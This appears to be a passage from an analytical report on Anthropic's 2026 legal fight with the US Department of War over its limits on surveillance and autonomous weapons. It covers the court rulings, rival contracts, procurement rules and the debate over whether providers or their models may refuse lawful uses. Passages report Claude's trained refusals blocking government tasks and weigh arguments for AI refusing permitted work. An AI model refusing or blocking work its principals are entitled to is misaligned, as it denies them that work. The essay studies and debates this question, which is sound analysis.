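| Which court hears a challenge | A federal trial court, here Lin's in San Francisco | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
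| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers.

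On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict. So contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported.

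### Lin's ruling against the government

The government can choose its suppliers, but it may not punish a company for criticising it. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

Lin found strong evidence of punishment in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". One reason Michael gave for the designation in his memo was that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

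The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic for rejecting the clause even if Amodei had said nothing in public. Lin rejected this partly because officials said in another government filing that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the concern, signing would not have removed it, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

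The judge also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The company had no chance to respond before the ban, though it could easily have corrected the department's mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely.

On the designation itself, Lin concluded that section 3252 covers hidden attacks by adversaries, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found faults in how the department had made its decision:

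- Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but there was no sign that he had done either.
- Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract.
- Michael finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

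The government's later conduct made its fears harder to believe. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no law authorised it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

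### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with the fact that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and the Venezuela episode had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

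The case turned largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed and gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly "to skilfully control". It read "deny", another word in the definition, as declining to allow something. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a company creates a supply chain risk if it controls its product so that customers cannot use it for certain things, even if its motives are good.

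The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, and Anthropic denied having a remote "kill switch". But the judges thought neither point addressed the problem, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

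The judges also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaints. Under the 2018 Act, the department can delay notice to a supplier if national security makes the matter urgent. The department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, let the company respond and refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority ruled that any failure to give earlier notice therefore did no harm. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

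The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Amodei's advocacy of AI safety as free speech. But it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and argued that it covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

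She also said that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she observed that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling has turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers.

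Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better. The majority's reading has some support, since Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with the broader "manipulate". But ordinary commercial software is full of controls that restrict customers, such as licence checks and limits on the number of users. If motive is irrelevant, almost any of these controls could meet the definition, and suppliers would depend on the secretary's restraint. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that Congress's discussion of the bill points to different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

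### Where the two courts conflict

The results differ mostly because the two laws use different definitions. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. An open refusal to change a contract is hardly subversion by an adversary, but it might count as manipulation by "any person".

The definitions do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had reacted to a contract refusal. Lin was also judging the president's ban and the order to contractors, which were broader and more angrily worded than the designation before the D.C. Circuit. But both designations came from the same negotiations and the same decision by Hegseth.

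Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he tied the designation only to the contract clause. Michael's complaints about the press and the scope of the sanctions support Lin's view. The ultimatum also weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage, since a saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet.

The 2018 designation remained in force after the September ruling, so Claude remained excluded from the department's systems and its contractors' defence work. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies could buy Claude, and defence contractors could use it for non-defence work.

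Both rulings could still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

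By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the split between the judges and the importance of the question also make a rehearing plausible.

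### What OpenAI and other rivals accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes parts of the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes", and lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but much of the published wording ties them to existing law and policy. The weapons limit, for instance, applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it might be able to loosen the limit without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not affect the limit.

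The original surveillance wording drew the most criticism, because US law lets agencies buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few days later, OpenAI announced extra wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The word "intentional" leaves a gap, since an agency that monitors foreigners may also collect many Americans' messages unintentionally.

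OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on weapons or other equipment in the field. It also keeps control of its safety software, and some of its staff with security clearance stay involved. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI can see and block more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. But it would still be hard for safety software to distinguish a lawful search from an abusive one, and a model in the cloud can select a target for a connected drone.

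Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He led a competitor that had just lost the work, so his opinion is hardly neutral. Some OpenAI and Google employees also sided with Anthropic, filing a brief in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

The department called Anthropic a risk partly because it might interfere with a working system, although Anthropic had no access to its installed models. OpenAI's safety software could actually stop a request. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of "manipulate", a future secretary who disliked those safeguards could designate OpenAI a risk too. OpenAI is protected because the department agreed to the safeguards, but the department might later withdraw that agreement.

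Other companies, including Google and Elon Musk's xAI, have reportedly accepted similar terms for classified work. The department could therefore replace Anthropic fairly easily, which made Hegseth's threat to leave more credible. If all the leading developers had kept the same two prohibitions, he would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies by law.

### The proposed procurement rule

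The government has also considered applying the "any lawful use" principle beyond the military. In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause for the AI contracts it arranges for federal agencies. Under the draft, suppliers would give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse a task because of their developers' discretionary policies.

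GSA issued the clause as a proposal and asked companies for comments, so the March draft was not binding. If it took effect in that form, it would affect many more agencies than Hegseth's order does. A welfare office or an immigration agency could use a commercial model in ways that the developer prohibits for everyone else. Suppliers could still decline to sell to the government, but after a sale they would have few ways to object to a lawful but harmful use.

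The draft would be hard to apply because it covers refusals by the model as well as contract terms. Developers do not write a separate rule for each refusal, and a model may decline a task because of its general training, a filter or a mistake. To be sure of complying, a supplier might have to train a separate model for the government.

### How much power the government had

Anthropic's contract with the department was worth at most $100 million a year. The company feared losing "multiple billions", and even $2 billion would be 20 times that amount. An ordinary customer of the same size that left could not have told thousands of other companies to leave too.

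Sanctions also affected Anthropic's business before any court could examine them. In the 27 days before Lin suspended the ban, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a non-military contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. A smaller company might have gone out of business before it could win in court.

Other suppliers now have a reason to avoid a similar dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. That fear could affect enforcement as well as negotiations, because a provider that discovered an agency breaking its rules would have to consider whether complaining might lead to a designation.

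But Anthropic kept both prohibitions, and its revenue continued to grow, although Lin's injunction protected it for most of that time. Government agencies also wanted Mythos for cybersecurity, which gave Anthropic some leverage. Most providers have neither a product that agencies want so badly nor enough money to fight the government in two courts.

The two sides were arguing about what a contract should prohibit in future, so the dispute reveals much less about misuse itself. No court found that the department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic did not accuse it of doing so. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it wanted neither.

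The department might have wanted the clause only to avoid negotiating with a supplier during an operation, or it might also have wanted to keep open uses that it was not planning at the time. Its statements fit both explanations, and the documents Lin examined do not show which is correct.

The case also did not test what happens when a provider catches a government breaking the provider's rules, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak, a journalist or the department itself. Even if Anthropic had been allowed to keep both prohibitions, it would have had to trust the department to obey them.

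## Whether a provider should overrule a lawful customer

Two courts considered whether the US government could punish Anthropic over its two prohibitions, but neither had to decide whether Anthropic was right to insist on them. A provider can overrule a lawful customer by declining a sale, writing a limit into the contract, or cutting off a use that has already begun. A reason that justifies declining a sale may not justify cutting off an army during an operation.

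### The case for provider limits

Defenders of provider limits mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. The law lags behind what AI can do, so some serious abuses are legal.
2. AI removes the need for many cooperating officials, who used to be a check on abuse.
3. A seller that can foresee serious harm from its product shares responsibility for that harm.
4. A provider may therefore refuse the work, even if it is lawful.

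An invented example shows how the law can fall behind. Suppose an agency buys location and spending records on 250 million adults from data brokers. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each person's file, reading them all takes about 21,000 years of full-time work:

250 million × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 21,000 years

Employing about 21,000 analysts at $100,000 a year each would cost $2.1 billion. At five cents a file, using a model to process all 250 million files would cost $12.5 million. Legislators had little reason to prohibit a project that no agency could afford. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the more general point that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

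The Pentagon answers that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, which is true of some methods but generally not of buying data from brokers. A better objection is that filling gaps in the law is the legislature's job, and legislators may have left a practice legal on purpose. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, told defence officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on their use of AI and that this was Congress's fault, not theirs, according to Newswav.

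Defenders can reply that a refusal keeps things as they are while legislators decide, whereas an agency that has already built the system will fight to keep it. Legislators may take a long time. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But this argument no longer justifies a refusal once the legislature has properly considered the use and approved it.

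### What cooperating officials used to prevent

*A Battle Is Raging* quotes Amodei as writing that his main fear about autonomous weapons is "having too small a number of 'fingers on the button'". A handful of people could then command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Surveillance also now needs far fewer people.

Suppose an abusive programme needs 200 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If AI reduces the staff to five, the chance falls to about 10%. Adding a provider with an independent 30% chance of objecting would raise it to about 37%, which restores some of the check the officials provided, but not most of it.

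Real officials do not decide independently of each other. Leaders promote loyal people, and officials who see their colleagues obey are more likely to obey too. One refusal may also fail to stop an order. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still mattered, because they caused a public outcry and Nixon resigned ten months later.

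Critics can also point out that officials sometimes obstruct policies that voters chose, so a government that depends on fewer officials may be more democratic. This is a fair objection to treating every refusal as heroic. But a government can usually replace an official who obstructs it or go to court, while people it is illegally spying on may have no remedy until someone reveals the spying.

A model trained to refuse abusive orders is a poor substitute for 200 officials. Singhal notes that institutions usually pass important judgements through several people, so one can catch another's mistake, whereas every copy of a model shares the same flaws. If one copy wrongly accepts an order, the others probably will too. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026), keeping a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before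 a lethal strike, only partly solves the problem, because one compliant officer could approve thousands of strikes.

### What a seller is responsible for

Engineers already accept some responsibility for what customers do. Under the international safety standard that Singhal cites, designers should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*, an essay republished from The Conversation, goes further. It argues that a company is responsible mainly to the democratic constitutional order, not to whichever administration is in power, and has a duty to resist autocratic demands and to warn the public.

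One argument against overruling a lawful customer is that nobody blames a paper manufacturer for unjust arrest warrants, even though it can foresee that some ministry will print them. On this view, the officials who order the arrests are responsible, and a government could hardly function if every supplier inspected its motives. The comparison works for a provider that sells a model for general office work. It works less well for one that hosts the model and knows what the customer is doing, because that provider performs the work itself, like a hired translator who can hear the interrogation. When Anthropic could not see the Department of War's prompts, it could foresee kinds of harm but not particular abuses, which is enough to justify a limit in the contract but not to accuse the department of abuse.

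Even if a provider shares responsibility, it may lack the right to interfere. The department feared that officers might have to call Anthropic during an attack, and no sensible military would accept a supplier on those terms. One official said Amodei had suggested such a call, but Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

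A buyer can plan around a limit agreed in advance, or buy elsewhere. A speaker at the Hoover Institution stressed that the department had accepted both of Anthropic's prohibitions in the summer of 2025. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation* that coercing the company violates the principles of free markets and freedom of conscience, and will deter other AI companies from defence work. The case for provider limits is therefore much stronger when a provider declines a sale or negotiates a restriction than when it interrupts a service.

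### The case against provider limits

Opponents have an argument of their own:

1. Elected governments and courts decide what is lawful.
2. Companies are unelected and self-interested.
3. A supplier's veto is itself a concentration of power.
4. Refusal hands the work to less careful suppliers.

One view is that a provider should supply any lawful use and leave objections to voters, legislators and judges. Hegseth is its most prominent defender. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds part of it. Techdirt quotes him telling employees who might approve of a strike on Iran but not the invasion of Venezuela, "You don't get to weigh in on that." But according to Aaronson, Altman also said publicly that he shared Anthropic's two limits. Reason (2026) reported that Amodei granted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Altman and Amodei both seem to think that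 a company may exclude a category of use but should not judge individual operations.

The right to decide what is lawful does not include a right to everyone's help. A doctor can decline to take part in a lawful execution without overruling the court that ordered it. If a government believes it cannot do without a product, a legislature can pass a law that compels the supplier to provide it and sets out compensation and appeals. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, rejects the charge that Anthropic was anti-democratic and points out that Hegseth could simply have ended the contract.

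The complaint about self-interest is harder to answer. Voters can remove an official who makes bad decisions, but only shareholders can remove a chief executive, as Briefly's *The next big power struggle* points out. At Anthropic, the founders' voting power makes even that difficult. The industry also can't be relied on to protect privacy. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens.

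However, self-interest usually pushes a provider to make the sale, so a costly refusal is some evidence of a sincere objection. When a reader of the Talking Points Memo essay commented that companies recognise no duty except making money, its author replied that this belief makes it harder for business leaders to take a moral stand. But a sincere executive can still be badly wrong.

The power to refuse is smaller than the power to command, since a provider that declines to help with surveillance cannot arrest anybody. But when thousands of institutions use the same model, its developer's opinions can affect them all. No legislature voted on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is 79 pages long according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*.

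After Anthropic refused, the opportunity went to OpenAI, whose lead robotics researcher then resigned over the contract, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*. It is unclear whether OpenAI is a less careful supplier, because it negotiated its own limits and kept more technical control than Anthropic had. A refusal can achieve less when another supplier steps in and still be worthwhile, and the argument that "someone else will do it" would excuse supplying almost anything.

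Opponents also cannot fully rely on both of their last two premises in the same case. If five good suppliers are available, one company's refusal achieves little, but it also gives the company little power over the government. The case for letting a provider decide is weakest when it is the only supplier that can do the work, because its refusal is then effective and its veto is a serious concentration of power.

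### Three thought experiments

Suppose the agency with 250 million files wants a model to use purchased data to score how likely each adult is to join a violent protest. No law forbids this, no agency has done it before, and the agency will keep the scores secret. All three premises about the danger apply, because the law predates the capability, a handful of staff can run the programme, and the provider can foresee that the agency will investigate many peaceful people.

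People who never learn their scores cannot sue, which weakens the usual argument that courts can correct abuses. The provider has good reason to decline, and the agency can still ask the legislature for explicit authority. If the agency wanted to search the same data for 40 named suspects under a judge's order, the provider would have much less reason to object.

Suppose the legislature authorises the scoring programme after a year of public debate, the courts can review the law, and an election is due in six months. The provider can no longer claim that the law has failed to keep up. It might still decline to take part as a matter of conscience, but it would struggle to describe this as defending democracy against the government.

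In another version, the governing party passes the law overnight, suspends the courts' power to review it and postpones the election. The use is still lawful, but most of the reason for deferring to the law is gone. Deference makes sense because people who lose a vote can challenge the result and try to reverse it. A provider should therefore consider what happened to courts, elections and the press as well as whether the new statute permits the use.

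A health ministry asks a provider to send the parents of 400,000 children vaccination reminders and answer their questions. Parents can ignore the messages. The provider's owner believes vaccines are a tool of state control and refuses.

The argument for provider limits gives the owner little support, because existing law covers such programmes well, the reminders coerce nobody, and the evidence does not support the fear of harm. But the owner sincerely believes that the harm is foreseeable, and if providers may judge for themselves whether their premises are true, the owner can make the same argument as Amodei. If the refusal delayed the reminders and caused 2% of the children to miss their vaccinations, 8,000 children would be unprotected because of one person's opinion.

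The ministry could buy from a competitor, so an ordinary provider should probably be free to decline the sale. Cutting off the programme halfway through would be worse, and so would a refusal by the only supplier able to do the work. Somebody outside the company should therefore be able to examine the provider's reasons.

### Narrower rules

Several proposals would give providers, or their models, less discretion. They would treat the three cases differently.

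| Rule | Analysis of purchased data | Newly changed law | Public health programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only clear seizures of power | Help, unless the aim is to keep someone in power illegitimately | Refuse if the government has disabled courts or elections | Help |
| Build models that follow the law | Help | Help, unless a higher law still forbids it | Help |
| Independent review | Wait for a ruling | Depends on whether the reviewers are still independent | The provider would probably lose |
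| Statutes that bind the buyer | Depends on the statute | Little protection, because the government changed the statute | No effect unless the statute also binds sellers |

A rule against helping with clear seizures of power would cover the worst outcomes and few ordinary policies. It resembles the tests of fair process, accountability and openness in Anthropic's constitution. It would prevent the vaccine refusal, but it would also permit a lot of harm. A government might profile every citizen without planning a coup, and the profiles would already exist if someone planned one later.

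Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed law-following AI in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes their proposal that advanced AI agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people who instruct them. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. An employee who commits fraud for an employer still breaks the law, so the employer cannot escape the law by delegating the crime. An AI agent that obeyed every order would remove that restraint.

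In Mali, where a consultant had Claude remove a warrant check from software for the intelligence service, a law-following model could have refused on the basis of Malian law, without the provider imposing its own politics. But the model would need accurate information about which law applies and whether a warrant exists, and officials could lie about both. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which do not apply neatly to AI systems. The larger problem is that a law-following model would score all 250 million adults if no law forbade it.

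Independent review would put disputed uses before people who work for neither the provider nor the agency. For classified work, these could be judges with security clearance. The United States has had a secret court for foreign intelligence surveillance since 1978, but it usually hears only the government's side. A provider that objects could argue the other side.

Reviewers would need a rule for what happens while they deliberate. Missile defence could continue and be reviewed afterwards, because people might die during a delay, while the scoring programme could wait a month, because the agency has never had the scores and can manage without them for that long. The executive might still appoint compliant reviewers or withhold information from them. Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often operate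 without any formal oversight.

Statutes that bind the buyer avoid most of the objections to corporate vetoes. Elected legislators write them, they apply no matter which company supplies the model, and they do not depend on the provider being able to see how the model is used. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the structural problems the dispute revealed in governing high-stakes AI matter more than whether Anthropic was right. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for binding limits in the annual defence bill.

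### Bills since the dispute

Democratic senators introduced several bills covering the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

| Proposal | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous and nuclear weapons | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, 17 March 2026 | No AI profiling of people in the US without an individual legal basis | Human judgement over lethal force; no AI execution of a nuclear launch | Referred to the Armed Services Committee; no vote by June |
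| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, 2 June | Would bar AI surveillance of Americans | Would bar most fully autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear launches or targeting | No co-sponsors when she announced it |
| Coons and Reed's bill, 8 June | Less specific than the other Democratic bills | Human judgement and the ability to intervene | Became the main basis of the Senate committee's text |

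Adam Schiff also put forward a bill, after telling Axios that he wanted "commonsense safeguards" on AI in warfare and surveillance (*Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026).

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (Slotkin, 2026) would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". This would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover purchased data. The department could never use AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. The bill would prohibit a military agency from running the scoring programme, but the FBI and immigration agencies could still run one because they are outside the department. It also sets no penalties and gives people under surveillance no new right to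 sue.

On weapons, the secretary could personally waive the requirement for human judgement for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more error-prone than trained human operators. Congress would have to receive notice within five days. The surveillance limits have no such waiver.

Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that she expected her legislation to enter the base text of the 2027 defence bill, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee included AI limits in the draft it finished on 10 June. But those limits mostly followed Coons and Reed, with substantial parts taken from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's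 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The committee's text sets stricter rules for weapons than for surveillance. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how the system chose its targets. The committee would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work as intended, but the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

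Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill would increase oversight of models already in use, but the Defense Department, which is the customer, would write the rules.

Disputes unrelated to AI have delayed the defence bill. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached a contentious bill on voter identification. The two chambers still had separate versions in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,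 so the Senate committee's limits on military AI were not yet law.
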